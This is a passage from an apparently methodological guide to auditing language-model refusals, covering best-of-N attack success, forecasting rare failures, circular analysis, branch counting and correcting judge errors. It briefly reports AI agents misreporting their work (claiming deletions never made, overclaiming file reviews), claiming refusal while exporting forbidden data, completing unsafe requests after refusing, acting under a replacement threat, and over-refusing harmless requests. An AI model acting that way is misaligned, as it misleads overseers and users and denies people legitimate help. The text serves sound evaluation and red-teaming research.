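The ranking of two searches can change as the number of attempts grows, even with the same items and judge. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. The attack that did worse with one attempt did better with 15. A comparison should therefore report success at several numbers of attempts, use the same items and judge throughout, and give the judge's error rates separately for each model and attack.

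### The chance of a failure in k attempts

For a prompt that fails with probability p, all k independent attempts end in refusal with probability (1 − p)^k, which gives the formula used earlier for repeats:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1 percent and k = 1,000, the chance is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent.

The formula applies to one prompt. A tempting mistake is to put the average p of a whole test into it and read off the share of items that will fail. Here are three invented models, each tested on 100 items with 1,000 attempts per item:

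| How the failures are spread | Average p | Expected failures in 100,000 responses | Items with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 items fail 0.1% of the time | 0.1% | 100 | About 63 |
| 10 items fail 1% of the time, the rest never | 0.1% | 100 | About 10 |
| 1 item fails 10% of the time, the rest never | 0.1% | 100 | 1 |

The average gives 63 items every time, which is right only if all the items are equally likely to fail. An item that fails 1 percent of the time is already almost certain to fail at least once in 1,000 attempts, so raising its rate to 10 percent increases the average but hardly changes that chance. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises, so its value at the average p is always at least as high as the average of its values (Jensen's inequality).

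The average failure probability is the right number to use when the auditor draws a new prompt at random for each of the 1,000 attempts. Every attempt then fails with that probability, so the chance of at least one failure in the run is 63 percent for all three models.

Real items differ greatly in their failure rates. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed repeated attacks on 159 HarmBench prompts. Each prompt followed the formula, but for most models the share of prompts broken rose much more slowly than it would have with identical failure rates, because some prompts had extremely low rates and took very many attempts to break.

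Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 unmodified harmful requests to five models 10,000 times each at temperature 1.0. They also collected one response to each under greedy decoding:

| Model | Items failed with one greedy response | Items failed at least once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
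| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo, putting the greedy rate of 0.3 percent into the formula gives almost 100 percent, when the correct figure is 17.9 percent. The greedy rate isn't exactly the average p at temperature 1.0, but that average would have to be about 0.002 percent for the formula to give 17.9 percent.

With this many attempts, small judging errors matter too. If a judge mislabelled one refusal in 10,000, it would report at least one false failure on 63 percent of items for a model that never failed. Olmo's low figure suggests this judge does better than that, at least on Olmo's responses, but a person should still read the rare responses that decide whether an item counts as failed.

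### Forecasting failures that the test is too small to show

A public service may answer billions of prompts, far more than any auditor can test. Several groups have tried to use a small sample to forecast failures at larger scale.

Feng and colleagues forecast what happens when an attacker makes more attempts on the same items. They make n attempts per item and fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve that describes how failure probabilities vary between items. One of its parameters, α, is small when many items have probabilities near zero. (This α is unrelated to the failure rate above.) Their preferred forecast for N attempts is

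share failing in N attempts = 1 − (1 − share failing in n attempts) × (n/N)^α

If 60 percent of items fail within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or about 80 percent. Treating all items as equally risky would give 99.99 percent. In tests by Feng and colleagues, forecasts for 1,000 attempts based on the first 100 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They warn that the fitted values hold only for the chosen items, attack, model and judge.

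It is less clear how far such a curve can be extended. After 100 attempts, an item that fails once in 10,000 usually looks the same as one that never fails, and these items determine the shape of the curve at higher numbers of attempts. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* describes a change from slow to much faster growth in success when an attack is strong. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law and attributes the apparent change to the limited number of items in the datasets.

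#### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tackle a larger number of different prompts. They estimate the probability p that each test prompt produces the harmful behaviour, which is informative even if no sampled response is a failure. They then convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

For the ten highest scores in the sample, they plot the score against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher, and fit a straight line. Extending the line gives the score that one prompt in n should exceed. In this invented example, the score rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in prompts:

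| Prompts | Score of the worst prompt | Failure probability of the worst prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% | Measured |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% | Forecast |

So for a model that looks safe on 1,000 prompts, a set of 100,000 would probably include one that draws a harmful answer about a fifth of the time.

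Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, using requests about dangerous substances. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72 percent were within that range, and 34 percent were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside the factor-of-ten range must have been far off. Most of these errors concerned very small probabilities, because the method measured the chance of one exact harmful answer. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku that sampled whole responses, 75 percent of forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time.

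All of these tests drew the small and large sets from the same source. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one set, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the other 2,050.

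One explanation is that a small sample can miss a whole kind of prompt. In another of their experiments, 0.32 percent of the prompts were specially optimised. A sample of 44 has about a 13 percent chance of including at least one of these, and a set of 891 has about a 94 percent chance. When the sample contains none, the fitted line describes only the ordinary prompts. A better line wouldn't help if the ordinary prompts reveal little about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its failures become easier to forecast, which a developer can do but an external auditor can't.

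#### Estimating small probabilities cheaply

Jones and colleagues' method needs a failure probability for each prompt, and measuring a probability of one in 10,000 by plain repetition takes tens of thousands of responses. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost by importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sample from that, and correct for the alteration:

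estimated p = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × (probability of x under the real model) / (probability of x under the unsafe version)

Here x is a response, h(x) is 1 if it is harmful and 0 otherwise, and k is the number of responses. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times more likely than the original model to give a particular harmful response, that response counts as a thousandth of a failure. With this correction, 500 responses can be enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. But the method requires access to the model's weights, which auditors often lack.

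Angell and colleagues also had a model write 25 neutral rewrites of each of 309 requests, and the probability of failure often changed by several orders of magnitude. They used the estimates for 30 percent of the rewrites to predict the worst case among the other 70 percent, and the predictions were good. This is an easier test than the ones above, because the larger set is only 2.3 times the size of the smaller one. If they split the data by rewrite instead of by request, as their description suggests, most requests also had rewrites in both sets.

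An auditor can therefore use a forecast as a warning that failures are likely at a larger scale, but a low forecast doesn't show that they are unlikely, because forecasts have been too low when the sample lacked a rare kind of prompt.

### Circular analysis

Testers who see no failures often change the prompts until some appear. This is a sensible way to search, but the changed prompts can't be used to estimate how often the model fails. Using the same results to choose prompts and to measure the failure rate is called circular analysis.

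Suppose a tester writes 1,000 variants, and the model fails on each 1 percent of the time. The tester collects ten responses per variant and keeps the variants with at least one failure. This leaves about 96 variants, which account for all of the roughly 100 failures, so their measured failure rate is about 10.5 percent. If the tester sends the same 96 variants again, the rate will fall back to about 1 percent. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

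The fall can be mistaken for the effect of a change to the scenario. Järviniemi and colleagues give the example of a scenario in which a company threatens to replace the model. A researcher adjusts the scenario until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehaviour. Some decrease was likely after any change, so the researcher can't conclude that the threat was responsible.

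When the researchers adjusted their own scenarios to elicit unsanctioned acts from models, they judged each change by its average effect over randomly drawn combinations of factors, rather than its effect in the one combination most likely to cause trouble. They also chose the models for these trials at random to avoid fitting the scenarios to one model's weaknesses.

A refusal audit can do the same and add a separate final test. The auditor draws some items and contexts at random for development and uses them to adjust the templates, the judge and the instructions to any evaluator agent. The auditor then fixes these, draws fresh items and contexts at random from the frame, and calculates the failure rate from the fresh draw alone. Collecting fresh responses to the old prompts would remove the effect of chance in the earlier responses, but the auditor would still be using prompts selected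 because they had produced failures.

Drawing a fresh sample doesn't make the scenarios realistic. If the auditor has rewritten every template to provoke failures, the sample gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate only for provocative templates. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how well their results apply to more natural settings. An auditor who wants a rate for ordinary use has to base the sampling frame on what users do, and keep it unchanged even if few failures turn up.

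### Counting conversation branches

Each time an evaluator agent goes back and tries again, as the one that Souly and colleagues used often did after a refusal, it creates a new branch, so one scenario can end with several outcomes. Here is an invented record for a request that the model ought to refuse:

| Branch | What the model does | What the evaluator does next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses | Goes back and tries again |
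| 2 | Refuses | Goes back and tries again |
| 3 | Refuses | Goes back and tries again |
| 4 | Complies | Stops |

Souly and colleagues report three ways of counting separately. Applied to this record, they give:

| Counting rule | Refusal rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last branch only | 0% | 100% |
| Any branch | 100% | 100% |
| Average over branches | 75% | 25% |

The any-branch rates add up to 200 percent because the record contains both a refusal and a failure. An auditor who reported only that 100 percent of scenarios had a refusal in at least one branch would hide the failure.

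Any-branch failure measures whether the evaluator's search found a model failure within its budget. Checking only the last branch gives the same result if the evaluator always stops at the first failure, but it can miss an earlier failure if the evaluator sometimes continues.

The evaluator's stopping rule can distort the average, even though it looks more like an ordinary failure rate. Suppose every branch has a 25 percent chance of failure, and the evaluator stops at the first failure or after four branches. A record that fails on its first branch scores 100 percent, while one that fails on its fourth scores 25 percent. The average over many records is about 42 percent. Dividing all failures by all branches gives the correct 25 percent, but only because every branch here is equally risky. In practice, the risk varies because the evaluator learns from earlier refusals and some scenarios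 are riskier than others.

The auditor can avoid the problem by also reporting the result of the first branch, before any restart. In the invented record, the model refused on that branch. The first-branch rate over randomly drawn scenarios can be compared with other single-attempt results, although it still depends on how the evaluator opens the conversation.

### Reporting a sample and a search together

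A random sample of prompts can show whether an update made failures more common, and how often users who aren't attacking the model will encounter them. Finding a single failure through a search doesn't distinguish a good model from a bad one, because nearly any model will fail if someone tries for long enough. Some people argue that only the search matters, because attackers don't pick prompts at random. This argument has some force for the most dangerous requests, where one reliable way past the refusal may be enough for serious harm, however rare it is among ordinary prompts.

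Jones and colleagues point out that an optimised search can find failures too rare to come up in practice, and can miss common ones by searching in the wrong place. Random sampling avoids this bias, but it misses failures that are rare or outside the sampling frame.

An audit can include both random sampling and a search for failures if it reports their results separately. Suppose an auditor finds four failures in 2,000 randomly drawn prompts, and two red-teamers with 40 hours each find failures on seven of 50 items. The sampled failure rate is 0.2 percent of prompts, while the search found failures on 14 percent of items. These counts can't be combined into a meaningful rate, because the number of prompts the red-teamers sent depends on how quickly they succeeded or gave up. The audit should report the search result with the hours spent, the number of attempts, the testers' access to the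 model and the items on which they found no failures.

Each method can still improve the other. When a red-teamer finds a failure, the auditor can draw random variants of that prompt to see whether the failure depends on one exact wording, and report the result as a rate for variants of that prompt only. If the failure involves a kind of context that the sampling frame lacks, the auditor can add that context to the frame, with a weight based on how common it is in use, and draw a new sample. The auditor keeps the original failure in the search results and does not count it in the new rate.

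## Deciding whether a response is a refusal

Someone has to decide which responses count as refusals, whether the auditor draws prompts at random or searches for failures. Most responses are easy to label, because the model either says it can't help or gives a complete answer. But when a model fails only a few times in a thousand, a handful of doubtful labels can double the measured failure rate.

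### Responses that are hard to label

The judge has to ask whether the model declined, and also whether it gave any of what the user asked for. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) shows why one question isn't enough. Some of its example responses contain neither a refusal phrase nor anything harmful, while another opens with a refusal and then gives the harmful content anyway. Asking both questions settles most of the hard cases:

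| Response | Model ought to refuse | Model ought to help |
|---|---|---|
| Gives part of what the user asked for, with warnings | Failure | Partial help |
| Declines, then answers anyway | Failure | Help |
| Never declines, but offers something safe instead | Indirect refusal | Over-refusal |
| Is garbled, breaks off, or only repeats the prompt | Invalid | Invalid |
| Declines in words but carries out the action | Failure | Help |
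| Reports a task as done without doing it | False report | False report |

The line between an indirect refusal and partial help is probably the hardest to draw. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compares model judges with human labels, uses a five-level scale. A response that seems to engage but steers away from the request is at level 2, and one that gives some relevant information with heavy caveats is at level 3. Everything from level 3 up counts as harmful, even if the information is wrong. This rule suits a refusal audit, which tests whether the model declines, but it overstates how dangerous the responses are.

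Invalid responses can easily be misclassified as refusals. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a judge labelled responses as refusals when they only repeated the prompt, and *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) warns against mistaking replies cut short by an overloaded server for a safety mechanism. Weidener and colleagues counted non-responsive replies as refusals in their main test but not in their test of alternative system prompts, so the refusal rates from the two tests aren't directly comparable. An auditor can resend a prompt when the reply is cut off, and should report how many responses remained invalid.

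#### Agents

An agent's words and actions can differ. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes a model that said it had to follow data protection rules while calling tools to query and export data it was forbidden to use. Anyone who read only the text would label this a refusal. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared chat refusals with tool use on 2,304 prompts and found that a model's chat refusal rate was a poor guide to its behaviour with tools. In the worst case, the gap was 66 percent of the requests the model had refused in chat.

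Agents also leave tasks undone without declining them. In one case from *AgentDecept* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota while clearing out an email account, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) looked at runs in which agents hadn't read all the files they were supposed to review. Depending on the model, 59 to 96 percent of these runs ended in a misleading report. Such a run is neither a refusal nor compliance. Under the judge instructions in *Workerville* (2026), a justified refusal is acceptable if the agent reports it honestly, but silently omitting part of the task is not.

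The judge therefore has to read the whole run, including the tool calls and the final message. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) measured how often agents that had first refused a safety-critical request went on to complete it unsafely. The rate was 10 percent or less for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, but 47 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60 percent for Mistral Large 3. An agent may also say it lacks the right tools. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) doesn't count this as a refusal, which seems right, since the agent might have complied if it had the tools.

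### Phrase lists, model judges and human readers

The simplest judge is a list of phrases such as "I can't", like the one used for ParaGuard's labels. It always gives the same text the same label, but it can mislabel a response with unusual wording. Word lists can also flag text by accident. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) tried a list of offensive words as a measure of bias and found that it flagged every refusal, because the software had split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" was on the list.

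A model judge can recognise a refusal in any wording, but its labels depend on its instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' responses to 400 HarmBench requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label them under 12 judge prompts. All 12 used the same definition of harm, yet DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent. Rewording the instructions, without changing their structure or the judge's role, moved it by up to 20.1 points. GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points. Copyright had the largest swing of any topic, at 39.6 points. Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which judge prompt was right.

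*A Coin Flip for Safety* has 6,642 human labels on responses to direct requests and automated attacks. Measured against these labels, four safety judges were right only slightly more often than chance. They would probably do better in an ordinary audit, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. That excluded most plain refusals, which are easy to judge. For the same reason, the study can't show how many harmful responses were missed by the judge that flagged them.

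Human readers are slow and disagree on borderline responses, but their labels can be used to measure a judge's errors. In Jordan's study, one author labelled 100 responses without seeing the model's name or the judges' labels. Most came from groups where judging errors were likely. The two model judges had given the same label to 89 of the 100, and the author agreed with that label on 81. In seven of the eight disagreements, the judges had labelled the response a refusal or partial refusal and the author labelled it compliance, an error that hides failures when the model should have refused.

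### What two judges agreed on in the refusal-compliance audit

Al Hasan and Biswas's 2026 audit shows that judges can agree closely on one kind of label and poorly on another. It covered 21 open-weight models, including Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Mistral and others developed in India, Korea and the Middle East. The prompts came from XSTest, OR-Bench, ToxiGen (hate speech about various groups) and BOLD (mostly harmless prompts about people, based on Wikipedia). Two judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, labelled each response as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance.

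| | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the judges' results (r) | 0.990 | 0.356 |
| Llama 3.1 8B's rate, Llama judge | 8.61% | 0.11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B's rate, Qwen judge | 8.71% | 1.12% |

The judges gave Llama 3.1 8B almost the same over-refusal rate but harmful compliance rates that differed by a factor of ten. They disagreed mostly about responses with partial disclaimers, indirect help, or a warning before the answer. The correlation may even overstate agreement, because it measures whether the two judges' rates rise and fall together. It would still be 1 if one judge's rates were always twice the other's.

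Both judge models were also among the 21 tested, so each labelled its own responses. To compare the judges' accuracy, Al Hasan and Biswas read 50 XSTest responses that they describe as disagreement cases. The human label matched the Llama judge in 47 cases and the Qwen judge in 41. If the judges had given different labels in all 50 cases, each human label could have matched only one judge, so there could have been at most 50 matches, but the reported counts add up to 88.

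The overall pattern still holds in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), where two judges had a kappa of about 0.95 on whether Gemini and DeepSeek responses were refusals, but only 0.47 and 0.21 on whether they were unsafe. Kappa tends to be lower for rare labels, which may explain part of the difference. But replacing one judge with the other also raised the overall measured rate of unsafe compliance from 6.4 to 17.4 percent.

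An auditor could count every response except a refusal as a failure. This relies on the more stable label but penalises harmless answers. The alternative is to judge how harmful each answer is, but judges disagree about harm. An audit should report both counts so that readers can see how many responses were neither refusals nor judged harmful.

### The refusal gap

Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal-Aware Red Teaming*, use the term refusal gap for the mismatch between a model's own decision to refuse and an outside evaluator's safety label. The model may refuse something the evaluator considers safe, or fail to refuse something the evaluator considers unsafe. They score the gap as

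gap = a × [refuses, labelled safe] × (1 − s) + b × [doesn't refuse, labelled unsafe] × s

Each bracket equals 1 if the description is true and 0 otherwise, s is the evaluator's estimate from 0 to 1 that the content is unsafe, and a and b are weights. With both weights at 1, a model that refuses a request with s = 0.1 has a gap of 0.9. If it refuses a request labelled unsafe, the gap is zero.

Chen and colleagues consider phrase lists too brittle for detecting refusals, so they use the model's internal activity, which an external auditor often can't see. They also aren't consistent about what the evaluator labels. In the formula, s is a rating of the prompt, but in the experiments the evaluators rated the responses. If a model gives a harmless answer to an alarming prompt, a gap appears only when the evaluator rates the prompt.

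A gap between the evaluator's label and the model's response doesn't show which is wrong. If the evaluator labels a question about killing a Python process as unsafe and the model answers it, there is a gap, but the model has made no mistake. An auditor can use the gap to choose which responses people should read, but shouldn't report it as a failure rate.

### When false alarms outnumber failures

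Suppose an auditor collects 10,000 responses from a model whose true failure rate is 0.1 percent. The judge catches 90 percent of failures and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other responses.

| | Responses | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 10 | 9 |
| All others | 9,990 | about 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 109 |

Only nine of the 109 flagged responses are failures. An auditor who used the share of responses flagged as the failure rate would report 1.09 percent, about 11 times the true rate.

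There is a standard correction for this, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it for failure rates:

true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that is (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, which is correct. But the numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers, so a slight error in the false-alarm rate changes the result a great deal:

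| False-alarm rate used | Catch rate used | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 90% | 0.10% |
| 0.9% | 90% | 0.21% |
| 1.1% | 90% | −0.01% |
| 1.0% | 80% | 0.11% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-alarm rate doubles the estimate or makes it negative, while an error of ten points in the catch rate hardly matters. The auditor has to estimate both from responses that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate:

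variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² × c(1 − c)/m₁] / (c − f)²

Here p is the flagged share of n responses, θ is the corrected rate, f is the false-alarm rate measured on m₀ non-failures, and c is the catch rate measured on m₁ failures. With 1,000 labelled non-failures and 100 labelled failures, the standard error is about 0.37 percentage points, nearly four times the failure rate. Even if the auditor knew f and c exactly, the standard error would still be 0.12 points, because the number of false alarms varies by chance between samples.

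*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends checking the judge's Youden's J (the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate) before trusting a correction, because the correction becomes unstable when J is small. This is good advice, but it wouldn't reveal the problem here. The judge in the example has a high J of 0.89, and the correction still fails because false alarms are ten times as common as failures.

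### When the judge reacts to the variant

Changes in a prompt's wording and context may affect the judge as well as the model, so a change in the label between two variants can come from the judge instead of the model.

In this invented example, the model fails equally often on plain and hypothetical variants, and the judge catches 90 percent of failures in both. But the judge raises more false alarms on the hypothetical ones:

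| | Plain variants | Hypothetical variants |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Judge's false-alarm rate | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| Share flagged | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| Corrected with the average false-alarm rate (2.5%) | −0.7% | 2.7% |
| Corrected with each group's own rate | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The raw labels show a false three-point increase in the failure rate under the hypothetical framing. Correcting both groups with the same average makes this increase slightly larger. Repeating each prompt doesn't remove it either, since the judge will make the same kind of error on the repeats.

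Fiedler found differences this large between models. On biology exam questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers and 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's. Using the same error rates for both models could make the less accurate one look better. Fiedler didn't vary the prompts in that test, but a judge whose errors depend on which model wrote the answer may well also make different errors when the answer is in the voice of a pirate rather than a lawyer.

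There is some direct evidence that a response's style affects how judges classify it. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested four safety judges on restyled responses, and Zhang reports that the share of harmful responses they missed rose by up to 24 percentage points. *Confusion is the Final Barrier* (2025) finds that model judges tend to rely on toxic-sounding language. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) shows that some safety classifiers treat a refusal phrase as a sign that the whole response is harmless.

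The auditor can test whether the prompt influences the judge's labels by pairing one fixed response with several variants of its prompt and having the judge label each pair. If the labels vary more across these pairs than when the judge labels the same pair repeatedly, the judge is reacting to the prompt. Showing the judge the original request instead of the variant removes that influence. The raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* worked this way. This is safe if the auditor has already decided whether the model should refuse in each context. The judge will still see any change in the style of the response.

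### Checking the labels

In the example with 10,000 responses, people can read all 109 flagged responses in a day or two. Reading them removes the false alarms without any correction and leaves nine confirmed failures, or 0.09 percent. But it doesn't find the failure that the judge missed, so the auditor also needs people to read a random share of the unflagged responses. That check is weaker, because if they read 1,000 and find no failures, there could still be about 30 among the rest.

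The auditor should draw the random share separately within each kind of variant, so that the judge's errors on role-play are visible even if it works well on plain questions. Readers should see the responses in mixed order, without the judge's labels. To estimate the catch rate, the auditor can also run confirmed failures from red-teaming through the judge, although these may be easier or harder to spot than the failures in the random sample.

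Adding a second judge, from a different developer and not itself under test, gives people more to review, because they should read every response that either judge flags. If each judge missed 10 percent of failures independently, the two together would miss only 1 percent, but judges often make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found some requests on which its judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong, so people still have to read a share of the responses that both judges passed.

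Sometimes the judge refuses to label a response or returns something the software can't read. Zhang discarded 4.6 percent of labels because they were unreadable. *JudgeSense* (2026) counts a judge's refusals separately, since a judge that refused everything would otherwise look perfectly consistent. In a refusal audit, people should also read the responses the judge failed to label, because a judge may be most likely to refuse when the content is most harmful.

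An auditor who sees no flags has particular reason to check the software. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* lists faults in its own tests, at least six of which made models look safer than they were. Such faults are easy to miss because people have little reason to look for a bug when the result is reassuring. Before the test, the auditor can plant known refusals, failures and garbled replies among the responses and confirm that each gets the right label.

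## How many samples a claim needs

Even if every label is right, a test without failures shows only that the model's failure rate is probably low, not that it is zero. How low depends on the number of responses and on how the auditor drew the prompts.

### What the sampling frame covers

A statistical bound applies only to prompts that the auditor could have drawn. If the sampling frame contains only single English messages, the bound doesn't cover Tamil messages or long conversations, however many responses the auditor collects. The frame for items can be a list, and the frame for contexts can be a table of factors with the probability of each setting. If a model writes the wordings, changing its instructions or the filters changes what the bound covers.

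The auditor also has to decide whether the claim covers only the tested items or a larger set from which they were sampled. For capability tests, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announcement of its report AI 800-3, separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider intervals because another draw could have produced different questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider set.

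In a refusal audit, the auditor has to decide whether the items, wordings and contexts tested are each the full set of interest or a sample from a larger one. If a contract names 200 requests that a model must refuse, the auditor doesn't need to generalise to other requests. The contexts would still be a sample, because no one can list every system prompt that a customer might write.

The wider set is often imaginary. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as random draws from a population that is "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". If an auditor's staff wrote 200 items themselves, the items are not a random sample, and a claim about similar requests assumes that they are typical. An auditor can avoid this assumption by collecting, say, 3,000 candidate items and drawing 200 of them at random, in which case the bound applies to the 3,000.

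### The bound after a clean run

Suppose the auditor draws n prompts independently, collects one response to each and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n.

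| Trials without failure | Exact bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

After 300 trials without a failure, the auditor can say that the failure rate is below about 1 percent, because a model with a higher rate would have passed all 300 less than 5 percent of the time. The rate could be much lower than 1 percent. The probability that it is below 1 percent isn't necessarily 95 percent, because that probability also depends on what the auditor believed before the test.

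One failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. An auditor who planned 3,000 trials to support a claim of "below 0.1 percent" and found one failure could claim only "below 0.16 percent".

A plan that allows no failures will therefore reject many good models. Suppose the true rate is 0.05 percent, half the limit that the auditor wants to establish. Larger tests can allow some failures and still support the claim:

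| Independent trials | Most failures that still support "below 0.1%" | Chance that this model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 22% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 44% |
| 30,000 | 20 | 92% |

The 3,000 trials in the first row are the minimum needed to make the claim. An auditor who wants a fair chance of confirming it needs about ten times as many if the model's true failure rate is half the limit.

### Why 12,000 responses are not 12,000 trials

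The formula assumes that trials are independent. In an audit with variants and repeats, many responses share an item, and models comply with some requests more readily than others, so responses to the same item tend to be correlated. Broadwater treats repeated responses as independent trials but warns that correlation between them would make the uncertainty estimates too optimistic.

An audit with 200 items, 20 variants of each item and three responses to each variant produces 12,000 responses. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3/12,000, or 0.025 percent, if the responses were all independent.

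But each item has 60 responses. Let ρ be the correlation between the labels of two responses to the same item. When failures are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a second response fails, given that the first one did. The design effect is the factor by which this correlation inflates the variance of the average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of responses per item. With ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 59 × 0.5 = 30.5. Dividing 12,000 by 30.5 gives about 393 effective trials, and the bound rises to about 0.76 percent, 30 times the naive figure.

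This calculation is only approximate, because the design effect describes the variance of an average, while the bound depends on the chance of seeing no failures. Two models with the same correlation can therefore have different bounds. Suppose a few items each fail half the time and the rest never fail, which gives ρ = 0.5. Sixty responses to a bad item would almost certainly reveal it, but the draw of 200 items could have missed the bad items entirely if they make up no more than about 1.5 percent of the frame. The average failure rate could then be as high as about 0.75 percent, close to the design-effect figure. If the items' failure rates instead follow a beta distribution, the curve that Feng and colleagues used for their forecasts, the same correlation gives a bound of about 0.32 percent.

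The auditor can avoid assuming a value for the correlation between responses to the same item by keeping only one randomly chosen response per item. This gives 200 independent trials, provided that the items and their contexts were drawn independently. All 200 are refusals, so the 95 percent upper bound on the non-refusal rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or about 1.5 percent. The other 11,800 responses were also refusals, so they can't raise this bound.

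If the claim covers only the 200 items in the test, the auditor doesn't have to account for the random choice of items. If every item also had its own random variants, the auditor can count each of the 4,000 item-and-variant pairs as a trial. This greatly reduces the bound on the average failure rate over those 200 items, to about 0.075 percent.

#### Zero failures leave the correlation unknown

The auditor in this example can't calculate ρ, which measures whether failures tend to occur together. With no failures, every label is the same and the formula for ρ divides zero by zero. The auditor therefore can't tell from these results whether failures would be spread evenly across items or all fall on one.

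An estimate of ρ has to come from elsewhere, such as the development sample, an older version of the model, or published results. In Heverin's tests of GPT-4o, described earlier, 18 of 65 base prompts had failures, and those 18 averaged four failures in 25 variants. If all 18 had failed four times, ρ would be about 0.09, and an uneven spread would make it higher. With 60 responses per item, a ρ of 0.09 gives a design effect of about 6, and the 12,000 clean responses then give a bound of about 0.15 percent.

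A new model may not have the same correlation. Its developer may have fixed the requests that failed often, leaving only scattered failures, or may have fixed most topics thoroughly and missed one. An auditor who uses a correlation measured on another model should report the bound for several correlation values, along with the 1.5 percent figure, which doesn't depend on the correlation.

#### The same contexts for every item

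So far, each item has had its own random variants. Many auditors would find it easier to write 20 contexts once and put all 200 items in each. This would still produce 12,000 responses, but the results for all 200 items would depend on which 20 contexts the auditor happened to write.

Items that share a context aren't independent, so the auditor can no longer count each item as a trial. To get independent trials, the auditor has to pair items with contexts, using each item and each context only once. The 20 contexts therefore allow only 20 trials, and if all of them are clean, the bound is about 13.9 percent.

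| Design and claim | Independent trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All responses assumed independent | 12,000 | 0.025% |
| Claim about these 200 items only, fresh variants for each | 4,000 | 0.075% |
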